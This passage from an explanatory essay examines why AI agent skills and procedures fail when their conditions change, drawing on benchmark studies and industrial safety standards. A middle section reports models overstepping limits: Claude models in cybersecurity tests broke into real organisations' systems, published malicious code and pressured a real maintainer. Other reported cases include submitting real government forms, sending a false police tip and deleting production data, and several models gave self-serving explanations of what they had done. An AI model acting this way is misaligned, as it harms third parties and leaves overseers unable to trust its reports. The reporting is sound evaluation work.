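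The sample of tasks and skills was also favourable. In a later version of the paper, one rule for accepting a task is that it must be significantly easier with skills than without. That version also rates the quality of the benchmark's skills at 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. An ordinary skill on an ordinary task may therefore help less than the average gain suggests. The 16 falls occurred even though reviewers had checked the skills for errors and usefulness.

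Writing longer skills to cover every condition may not solve the problem. The most comprehensive skills lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points, although that figure comes from only 140 runs. Li and colleagues also asked agents to write their own instructions before starting a task, and the average pass rate fell by 1.3 points across the five combinations where they tried this.

### Changing only the skill

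A lower pass rate doesn't show how a skill caused harm, so Dong and colleagues looked for pairs of runs at the same task in which the agent failed with one skill but passed with no skill or a different one. Both runs used the same model, agent software, files and test, so only the skill was meant to differ. The tasks came from SkillsBench and from SWE-Skills-Bench, a collection of 490 programming tasks, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6. To get more comparisons, they searched two public skill-sharing sites for skills with similar names and descriptions. The agent could choose whether to load the skill it was offered.

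They found 665 candidate pairs, then removed duplicates and cases with weak evidence. That left 307 failures they attributed to a skill. In 125 of these, the agent failed the task. In the other 182, it passed but took longer and used more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than in the comparison run, and the time, the token count or both more than doubled.

The researchers had to read the records because an agent's results vary between runs even when nothing changes. If an agent passes a task half the time whatever skill it has, a quarter of paired runs will show a failure with the skill and a success in the comparison run. Tracing a failure to something in the skill gives better evidence than the outcome alone, though it depends on the researchers' judgement. The 307 cases don't show how often skills cause harm, because the researchers were searching for failures and compared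 many versions of the same skills.

For 87 of the 125 failed tasks, the agent in the comparison run had another skill. When the same failure could be compared with either a run with no skill or a run with another skill, Dong and colleagues kept the comparison with no skill, so the agent may well have failed many of these 87 tasks with no skill too. In those cases, the skill was worse than another skill but may have done no harm compared with having none. The other 38 cases are stronger evidence of harm because the agent passed without any skill.

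### Relevant skills with a wrong step

Most of the harmful skills were about the right topic. Dong and colleagues judged the skill wrong for the task as a whole in only 2 of the 125 failures. Their example is a skill for building applications that search documents before answering. It led the agent to treat a maintenance task on a programming library as outside the skill's scope, so the agent did not create the required example files.

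In 86 of the 125 failures, the agent did not correctly build what the task asked for. It got a required element wrong in 46 cases, left one out in 36, and did not finish in the other four because the skill's procedure was too long. Another 24 failures came from putting the work in the wrong place, and 13 from using a different software setup from the one in the test.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, it divided exports minus imports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. In the comparison run, it did multiply by 100. A plain ratio would have been right if the spreadsheet had asked for a fraction. A step can therefore be wrong for a task even when the skill as a whole fits, and comparing the task with the skill's description would not catch the error.

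An agent can also mistake an example for a complete list. One task required a program that answers questions from documents, with adjustable settings for both the document search and the language model. The skill's example included only the search settings, and the agent built only those. Dong and colleagues attribute many such failures to agents treating a skill's examples and defaults as the task's requirements.

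In a third case, the agent tested its work in the wrong conditions. It had to add a file to openpyxl, a spreadsheet library, but the project's copy was too old to run. With the skill, the agent installed a modern version elsewhere and checked its file against that. The work failed the benchmark's test, which used the project's copy. In the comparison run, the agent repaired the outdated line in the project's copy, so its work could run there.

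The 182 costly successes mostly came from extra work. In 67 of them, the main cause was repeated testing, debugging or checking after the agent had built the main result. In another 43, it was the length of the skill's main text, which the model had to process again at each step. When the agent ran the extra checks, nobody knew that both runs would pass, so the checks look wasteful only in hindsight. An instruction to run every test might be excessive for a small change to a private script but sensible for a change to a company's payment system.

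### Skills written from earlier runs

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a skill is more useful than the record it came from. For each task, they selected five earlier runs and turned them into a skill or a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done. They then reran the task with the skill, the record or neither. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with neither. The skill's advantage over the record was 6.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 11.36. Its advantage over neither was 2.84 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

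A record can include dead ends and incidental details that a skill leaves out. About 10.6% of runs with a record timed out, compared with 4.4% of those with a skill. In one task, the agent had to speed up a web shop's checkout, which needed the customer's details, the shop's settings and the customer's profile. The checkout couldn't request the profile until it had the customer's details. When the agent used the record, its checkout also waited for the settings before requesting the profile, and took 915 milliseconds against a limit of 800. The skill included advice to start each request as soon as the information it needed was ready, and with it the checkout took about 712 milliseconds.

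The quality of the earlier runs mattered a great deal. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded with no skill, with a skill made from five successful runs, and with a skill made from five failed runs. Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench Pro are collections of command-line tasks.

| Agent and tasks | No skill | From five successes | From five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
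| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9 | 74.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

In all six settings, agents did worse with skills made only from failed runs than with no skill. When at least one of the five runs used to make a skill succeeded, agents did better with the skill than without it in 28 of 30 comparisons. Failed runs can show a model what to avoid, but they may not contain a complete sequence of steps that worked. The 528 matched comparisons included the skills made only from failed runs and used one run per task in each condition, which may be why they showed a smaller advantage over no skill.

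Jiang and colleagues tested each skill on the task that had produced it. The large gains in the table therefore suggest that a skill can preserve a working procedure well enough for an agent to repeat it, but not that the skill would work on a different task.

The model that writes a skill also needs to be told which runs succeeded. A skill written from three successful and two failed Codex runs on Terminal-Bench 2 gave a success rate of 78.1%. When the researchers hid the outcomes from the model writing the skill, the rate was 58.7%, about the same as with no skill. The results for Gemini CLI on the same benchmark are harder to interpret. Hiding the outcomes cut the rate from 79.2% to 42.3%, even though all five runs had succeeded. Some other difference, such as the wording of the instructions for writing the skill, may have contributed.

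In the matched comparisons, a model acting as judge classified 10.0% of the runs with a skill as cases where the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance. Jiang and colleagues say that the guidance was often plausible, but the agent missed a condition or kept an assumption that no longer held. This figure is rough because the category includes both following a skill too closely and not following it. The judge also labelled 10.4% of the runs without a skill as successes guided by one.

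A skill may also depend on the *agent framework*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. To test transfer between frameworks, Jiang and colleagues took skills made from Codex runs, gave them to Gemini CLI, and compared its results with and without them. The model changed along with the framework, so the test can't show which of the two a skill depends on. A company that changes frameworks could run the same comparison on its own tasks.

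### Choosing among a hundred skills

In these comparisons, the researchers had already matched each skill to its task, but in practice an agent may have to choose from a large collection. Jiang and colleagues placed the right skill for each SkillsBench task in a pool with unrelated or similar ones and recorded which skills the agent opened or used. They measured *precision*, the share of those skills that the benchmark lists as right for the task. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, average precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success stayed fairly stable, at 36.4% with the smallest pool and 39.3% with the largest.

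The two results are compatible because each extra skill the agent opens lowers its precision, but the benchmark scores only the finished work. The published figures imply that each task had one right skill. If so, an agent that opens every skill has a precision of 20% in a pool of five and 1% in a pool of 100, but it reads the right skill in both cases.

Gemini CLI opened the right skill in about two-thirds of its runs with either pool, while its precision fell from 16.9% with the smaller pool to 0.7% with the larger one. An agent that opened the whole pool in two-thirds of its runs, and nothing in the rest, would have similar precision, at about 13% and 0.7%. Other skills may also contain useful steps, and an agent can complete some tasks with no skill at all. The experiment compared pools of different sizes with each other, so the stable success rate does not show how much the skills helped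 at any size.

When agents had to choose skills from their descriptions without doing the task, precision fell much less, from 70.0% to 63.7%. Similar skills lowered precision more than large numbers of skills did. In pools of 100, precision was 77.8% when the other skills were very different from the right one, but only 43.7% when they resembled it. The company would create a pool of similar skills by storing one skill for restarting web servers and another for restarting databases.

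### Harm that a test container does not show

Reading a hundred skills takes time and tokens, but running a script from the wrong one could destroy data. The benchmarks would record that damage only if it affected something the test checked. The agents worked in disposable environments, so a deleted database meant at worst one failed run, and the next run could start from a fresh copy. These studies therefore don't measure physical harm or the effects of permanent loss, which an agent on a live system might cause.

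The number of runs is also too small to reveal rare disasters. Suppose a skill raises the success rate by 16.2 percentage points but destroys irreplaceable data once in 1,000 uses. Thirty-five runs would have only about a 3% chance of including such a loss. If the loss costs more than 162 times what a successful run is worth, the company would be better off without the skill, even though the benchmark would almost certainly show only the gain.

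A failed run does not necessarily mean that the skill was out of scope. Among Jiang and colleagues' runs with a skill, the judge attributed 7.4% to errors in the agent's algorithm and 11.7% to checking the work without running it. The figures for runs without a skill were similar, at 8.3% and 12.5%. The agent may also pass with an out-of-scope skill, for example if the company's test checks only that the order database responds after a restart.

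## AI agents that act on live systems as if they were test systems

Suppose the company gives its AI agent a practice copy of the website, with invented customers and orders, to learn to repair a damaged database. In the copy, the quickest repair is often to delete the database and rebuild it. The agent does this 200 times and nobody loses anything. Then someone leaves the address of the live database in the copy's settings, and the same commands delete real orders.

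The scope condition is that the agent's actions affect only the test system. The agent's entry condition is usually a label, such as a machine name or a sentence in its instructions saying that this is a test. The label stays the same even if someone replaces the test system with a live one. Inspecting the system may not show the agent which kind it is either, because people build test systems to resemble live ones.

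### Four exercises with an open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests for cases where a Claude model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which this could have happened. It describes three incidents, across six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

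The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. This harms nobody if the exercise is isolated from real systems. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the information.

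In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How its written reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
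| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | A replica of the internet, and later real | It stopped by itself |

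Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

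### The case for blaming the setup

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. On this account, the models misapplied a method that suits a sealed exercise, after people had left the exercise unsealed and told the models it was sealed.

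Two of the exercises had also become impossible. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic later replayed that run from the shutdown with an added command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time.

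Opus 4.7's behaviour also fits this account fairly well. In replays from its run, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, since the model had already written that it was. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site and changed nothing. A firm instruction from the user cut the figure to zero. The model's mistake was mainly about permission, and correcting it changed what the model did. But the model had made little effort to find out whether it had permission, since its reasoning questioned who owned the site or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays.

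### What better evidence changed

By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both the setup and the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In its September assessment, it withdrew its July claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic had based that claim on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now described two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

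A false belief that the system is a test does not fully explain this behaviour. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of unchanged replays and in 88% of replays with added signs of a real system, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both conditions. It stopped using that route only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

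In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. By the same calculation as for the restarts, going ahead makes sense only if the harm would be less than 19 times the benefit at 5%, or less than 99 times at 1%. The benefit was one solved practice puzzle, and the possible harm was an attack on strangers' computers. In follow-up questioning of this kind, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7% of the time.

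The evidence for biased reasoning is more mixed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled about 1% that way. That gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context and had to say whether it was real, whereas the original often ignored that question. Someone told that an exercise is simulated can reasonably take a convincing website for a good imitation.

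Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge the risk to real systems as the run went on, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the plan, but in about 15% by its 250th action, although by then it had seen more signs of the real internet.

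The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed in July, when Anthropic cited it as grounds for cautious optimism. In replays from the moment it recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

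### Why this is more than misapplication

An engineer who deletes a live database because a colleague has labelled it "test" has misapplied a sound procedure. If he sees customers' names in it, admits that they could be real and deletes it anyway, he also judges poorly how much risk to take with other people's property. A correct label would prevent the first error but might not improve his judgement. Mythos 5 resembles the engineer who recognises the risk and goes ahead. Similarly, some models in Yang and Wang's tests stated a flaw and still reported the problem as solved.

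Comparing models under the same setup helps separate the two explanations. Anthropic gave other models the record of Mythos 5's run up to the point of commitment, including the false statement about internet access. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. The false statement therefore can't fully explain the attack. Mythos 5.1, a newer version, declined about 75% to 85% of the time on each of the three records replayed this way. Opus 5 was less consistent across the records, and it almost always went ahead on the research model's record.

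Another Mythos 5 incident is stronger evidence because the model had been given internet access deliberately, not by mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had provided it for an exercise on a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. The institute found that the model continued even when told that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

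Anthropic looked for the cause of this behaviour in Mythos 5's training and found no single cause. Many training tasks use imitation websites, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. In one such task, Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own and used a colleague's, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This would be distribution shift, but the behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so training did not simply keep reinforcing it.

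The final training also omitted some tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that a job was impossible. Anthropic had worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees preferred the version trained without them. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version trained with more tasks of this type scored a median of 2, compared with 4 for Mythos 5.

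Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The review therefore can't independently verify what happened in the incidents.

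### Practice forms and staging databases

Agents can also confuse practice and reality when nobody has asked them to attack anything. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several further cases of unintended actions. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form, and it did this several times in the same evaluation. It may have mistaken the real form for another practice copy or treated any form that would open as good enough, and the submissions alone are consistent with both explanations.

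In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during automated testing. Its instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes Anthropic as saying the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". The police said it was unacceptable that the tip took two months to detect and report.

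In April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data, the live data that a business runs on, at the software company PocketOS. It had been working in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system where developers test changes before release. The deletion is better established than its causes, because the account of how it happened comes from the company's founder, who has an interest in where the blame falls.

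The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A model asked to explain an earlier action can give a plausible reason even if that reason played no part. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had none. To find out why the agent at PocketOS deleted the data, an investigator would do better to examine the record of its commands and permissions, then replay the task on a disposable copy of the system, changing one condition at a time.

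### Why the counts are not failure rates

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not the chance that an agent will attack a real system, because the total counts runs in which internet access was merely possible. The rate could be far higher among runs in which the model had a connection and could not reach its target. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so they are not six independent failures, and the first search missed a seventh run.

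The figure also does not apply to ordinary use. The models had instructions to break into something, worked for 10 to 34 hours and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Most users' tasks involve none of these conditions. But ordinary agents are often deliberately given access to live systems, which the models in these exercises were not supposed to have.

Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise gives much higher figures. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. These aren't rates for ordinary use either, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also wrote that the situation was fake in some way, which was true in the simulation.

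The number of similar tasks that ended without harm is missing for both PocketOS and the government forms. The company could collect it for its own agent by logging every task that could have changed live data, whether or not anything went wrong.

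## Checks before a procedure is used in new conditions

A company can catch some errors when somebody proposes to use a procedure in new conditions, whereas a log of an agent's risky tasks helps only after the agent has carried them out. The four checks to make at that point are to state the procedure's scope, compare the new use with that scope, test the differences that matter, and name the changes that will require *revalidation* (testing the procedure again because its conditions or use have changed). Several industries have turned parts of this process into formal rules, and AI researchers have started to develop similar checks for skills.

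### Three requests to use the restart script

Suppose three teams ask to use the restart script, which has worked 3,000 times on web servers. The first team has bought web servers from a different manufacturer. The second runs a customer database on InnoDB, the storage format that can recover from an interrupted write. The third runs the order database on MyISAM, the format that an interrupted write can corrupt.

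Stating the scope is the hardest check, because the log omits conditions that never varied. The staff can work out much of the scope from what the script does. The script wipes the machine's memory, so the memory must not hold the only copy of anything. It interrupts writing, so a half-finished write must not cause damage. It restarts the machine again after 40 seconds, so the machine must be running again by then. The staff can compare each request with these three conditions.

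| Proposed use | Only copy of data in memory? | Damage from a half-finished write? | Back within 40 seconds? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web servers | No | No, they store nothing | Yes, in a timed start | Accept |
| InnoDB customer database | No, it logs its changes on disk | Unlikely, but untested here | Not after a long write | Test with a longer wait |
| MyISAM order database | Possibly | Yes, the manual warns of it | Yes | Refuse |

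The new web servers differ from the old ones in make, age and price, but none of that affects the three conditions, so one timed start is enough to accept them.

For the InnoDB database, the team gives the script a longer wait and runs it on a spare copy in the middle of a write, then checks that every completed change is still there. The team needs 300 trials without a failure to show that the chance of a loss is below about 1%. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 50 hours on one spare machine, or roughly a weekend. The writes should vary in size, because 300 restarts during small writes would provide little evidence about large ones.

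The staff could also spend the weekend testing the MyISAM database, but they would probably only confirm what is in the manual. They refuse the team's request to use the script and instead alert an engineer when that database hangs. The team can apply again if it moves the orders to InnoDB.

The fourth check produces a short list of changes: developers start keeping customers' data on the web servers, a database changes its storage format, machines take longer to start, or somebody edits the script. The people who make those changes need to see the list, so it belongs on the form developers fill in before a release.

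### Operational design domains

Developers of self-driving vehicles state the scope of a system as its *operational design domain*. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term for the conditions in which developers designed a system to work, such as places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides common headings for describing them. Scenery covers roads and fixed surroundings, environmental conditions include weather and light, and dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Part of the entry for an imaginary motorway system might look like this:

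| Heading | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways with a central barrier and visible lane markings | Roadworks, toll plazas |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, rain up to 5 mm an hour, visibility of at least 200 metres | Snow or ice on the road |
| Dynamic elements | Speeds up to 100 km/h, cars, lorries and motorcycles | Pedestrians on the carriageway |

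Suppose the developers of a self-driving car list the conditions in which it is allowed to drive and those in which it is forbidden to, and smoke from a burning field is on neither list. If they treat every unlisted condition as allowed, the car may drive into smoke that blocks its cameras' view. If they treat every unlisted condition as forbidden, the car has to stop or hand over control whenever it meets something new, including a harmless new design of road sign.

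Listing effects instead of causes reduces the problem of unforeseen conditions. The visibility limit in the table covers smoke, fog and dust, even if nobody thought of smoke. The nuclear industry made a similar change when it based procedures on plant readings instead of named accidents. But the method works only for effects that somebody has chosen to measure. For example, grain spilled from a lorry can make the road slippery without reducing visibility, so a visibility limit would not detect the hazard.

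Even a complete list of conditions would leave a great deal to test, because ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 combinations. A car that copes with rain and low sun separately may fail when the sun reflects off a wet road. A design domain also lists the conditions developers intend the car to handle, which may include some they haven't tested. They can write "rain up to 5 mm an hour" after driving only in drizzle, so a buyer or regulator needs to know which entries the tests covered.

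### Simulations and components with a good record

NASA wrote a standard for simulations partly in response to the findings on the loss of Columbia. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), separates an assessment of the model, which covers how the developers validated it, from an assessment of its results, which covers how people are using it. A well-validated model can therefore still do badly on the assessment of its results. The 2016 edition used the term *limits of operation* for the boundary beyond which a model's accuracy is unknown, and required a warning on results from outside it.

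Software can also enforce such limits. According to NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008), the first edition responded to a request for practices such as stopping users from entering values "that are out of bounds". Such an interface would have stopped engineers from using the Crater model on the foam that hit Columbia. Blocking these values prevents a manager from mistaking an extrapolation for a tested result, but it also leaves engineers without a rough answer when they have no better tool. A prominent warning may be more useful in that case.

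IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers the reuse of parts that have worked well for years. Under its 2010 edition, such a part counts as *proven in use* only if records show that the earlier conditions were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where the conditions differ, engineers have to analyse and test the differences. For Ariane 5, that would have meant comparing its trajectory with Ariane 4's.

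A service record also has to be very long. For a safety function that runs continuously, the lowest of the standard's four levels allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest allows fewer than one per 100 million. By the rule of three, a manufacturer relying only on failure-free service would need about 300,000 hours for the lowest level. A single unit would take 34 years to run that long, and about 34,000 years to run long enough for the highest level. Ten thousand units could meet the highest level's requirement in about three and a half years, but only if somebody recorded their failures and they all worked in conditions like the new ones. If 9,000 of them ran in heated offices, those units would add little to the case for using the part in an unheated shed.

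### Management of change in chemical plants

American rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals deal mainly with the fourth check. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the workplace safety agency OSHA enforces, requires employers to have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before a change, employers must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, who must authorise it, and which operating procedures need changing. They must also train the affected workers before restarting that part of the plant.

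The question about operating procedures would have helped the company when its developers moved the shopping baskets into memory, because they would have had to ask which instructions relied on the old arrangement.

The regulation also requires reviews at set intervals. Employers must certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate, and must update and revalidate the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years. These reviews can catch a change that nobody reported, though possibly years after it was made.

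A *replacement in kind*, which the regulation defines as one that satisfies the design specification, needs no change review. Without this exemption, a plant would have to review every new bolt. But a specification can leave out the condition that matters, as it did for Ariane 5's guidance unit. For example, a replacement pump might meet every stated requirement for pressure and flow and still have a seal that the plant's chemicals dissolve, if nobody specified the seal.

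The conditions a procedure was tested in can also include the people who were working at the time. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when staffing changes need a review. Mergers and budget revisions may also affect safety in ways that call for one. The author guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel specialists have read the memorandum. The restart script, for example, might be safe on a database only while somebody on the night shift knows how to restore a backup.

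### Outdated skills as broken contracts

Chemical plants rely on employers to report their own changes, but an AI agent's skill may depend on websites and software that other organisations change without notice. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that treats an outdated skill as a broken contract with its environment.

SkillGuard first searches a skill's text for mentions of things outside the skill, such as web addresses, software versions and settings. A language model adds less explicit mentions and labels each one *operational* if the skill relies on what it refers to, or *incidental* if not. For example, a version number is operational in an installation command but incidental in a comment. SkillGuard then checks only the operational mentions, either against a list of known changes or against live sources such as public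 software registries. If a mention no longer holds, SkillGuard reports which one and where it appears.

The labels are meant to prevent false alarms, and in the main test SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where the skill was still valid. A simpler monitor that checked every value raised them in 40% of valid cases. But 349 of the 599 cases involved no change or only new formatting. The other 250 were harder because a value had changed without affecting the skill. With no false alarms in those 250, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the false alarm rate for such cases.

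SkillGuard missed far more than it wrongly flagged. It caught between 24% and 76% of known outdated cases, depending on the language model it used. The breakdown for the best model covers only 42 cases. SkillGuard caught 32 of them, including every changed web address and version number but only three of five changes in how data was organised.

A live test on 49 skills is closer to ordinary use, because nobody gave SkillGuard a list of changes. Fan and colleagues had decided beforehand that 22 of the skills were outdated. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, and missed the other ten. The researchers later judged that the two remaining flags were also correct. But one of them was for a redirected documentation link, which they elsewhere give as an example of a change that may be harmless, so the original count of 12 correct flags seems safer.

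An alert from SkillGuard is a good reason to check a skill, but SkillGuard misses too many outdated skills for the lack of an alert to be a good reason to trust one. Of the 35 skills it did not flag, ten were outdated. A company that assumed these 35 were current would therefore be wrong in about 29% of cases, compared with 45% if it assumed that all 49 skills were current.

An alert can also help a model repair a skill if it identifies the assumption that no longer holds. Given that information, a model fixed 25 of 32 outdated skills, compared with 2 of 20 when the researchers told it only that the skill was out of date. They counted a repair as successful if the new value appeared and the old one was gone, which doesn't prove that the skill worked. All three repairs failed when the login method had changed, since that usually requires new steps and not just a new value.

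The largest gap is a condition that the skill never mentions. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SkillGuard can miss assumptions that are implicit or show only when somebody runs the skill. For example, the company's restart skill doesn't mention stored data, and moving the baskets into memory wouldn't change any public web page or software version. SkillGuard also checks whether the environment has changed since somebody wrote the skill, not whether the skill suits a new machine.

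### Written limits for skills

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, recommend that authors write such conditions down. Their October study lists 17 practices for writing skills. One is to state which tasks, objects and conditions a skill supports, including cases where it does not apply. Another is to say which changes make earlier checks invalid and which results the agent must check again. This second practice mainly concerns changes made during a task, such as correcting a figure after checking the spreadsheet, but an author could use the same kind of list for retesting the skill itself. The company could rewrite its restart skill like this:

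The `restart-web-server` procedure is for a web server that stores no data and has stopped responding. It should not be used on databases or on servers that keep customers' data in memory.

Tested: 3,000 restarts of web servers that stored nothing.
Must be back within: 40 seconds.
Retest if: servers start to store data, start-up gets slower,
  this script changes, or another AI model runs it.
```

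The exclusions belong in the description, which agents use to choose a skill.

The evidence for the 17 practices is fairly weak. Cheng and colleagues began with ten groups of runs, covering nine tasks, in which some skills passed every time and others failed every time. A language model looked for patterns in the skills and the records of the runs. Two of the researchers then checked the patterns against the records, looked for other explanations and examined further cases. Nobody ran the same skill with and without a statement of its limits, so the better skills may have succeeded for other reasons, such as having more careful authors. The researchers call for controlled tests of each practice.

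They also report that the same skills helped some combinations of model and agent framework and hurt others on 32 of 87 tasks. This is weak evidence that a skill should be retested whenever the company changes its model, because each pass rate comes from only three runs. If agents pass a task half the time with or without a skill, chance would produce at least one gain and one loss among the nine combinations about 95% of the time. The records of individual runs are better evidence. On one exam-scheduling task, an agent using a DeepSeek model passed three times without skills and timed out three times with them. The skills favoured a method called integer programming, and in one run the agent made a mistake using it and spent its time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills.

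Cheng and colleagues tested a form of the second check, comparing a skill with its new use. They listed the operations each task required and ranked skills by how many of those operations each supported. One task involved laboratory results in unknown units. The skill that first seemed most relevant converted medical units, but only if the user knew the original unit. The new ranking put it below a skill that gave guidance on standardising units and removing incomplete records. Across 23 tasks, the success rate was 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points higher with the top-ranked skill than with the one that first seemed most relevant. With three runs per task, that is three or four extra successes in 69 runs. The researchers devised the method after seeing results on the same tasks.

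The effect was larger in simulated household tasks, such as cooling an item and putting it in the right place. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that an agent succeeded 71.9% of the time when software picked skills by similarity of meaning alone. Checking each skill's written conditions raised this to 89.1%, and having a second model judge whether the skill fitted raised it to 95.3%. The fully trained agent succeeded 78.6% of the time with no skills, so picking by similarity may have been worse than having none. That comparison is uncertain because the filters also operated during training, so the agents may have differed in more than the skills they received. Simulated household tasks also differ greatly from work on a live database.

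A procedure's limits may go unrecorded even when there is a place to write them. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a service from their company, Zep, that writes skills from records of earlier runs. Each skill has fields for when to use it, when not to use it and what must be true first, but a field can be empty, and the version that agents read leaves out empty fields. An agent then can't tell whether nobody looked for exceptions or somebody looked and found none. The log is enough to establish that the restart skill hasn't been tested on databases, so writing "not tested on databases" would be more useful than leaving the field empty.

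### What the checks cost

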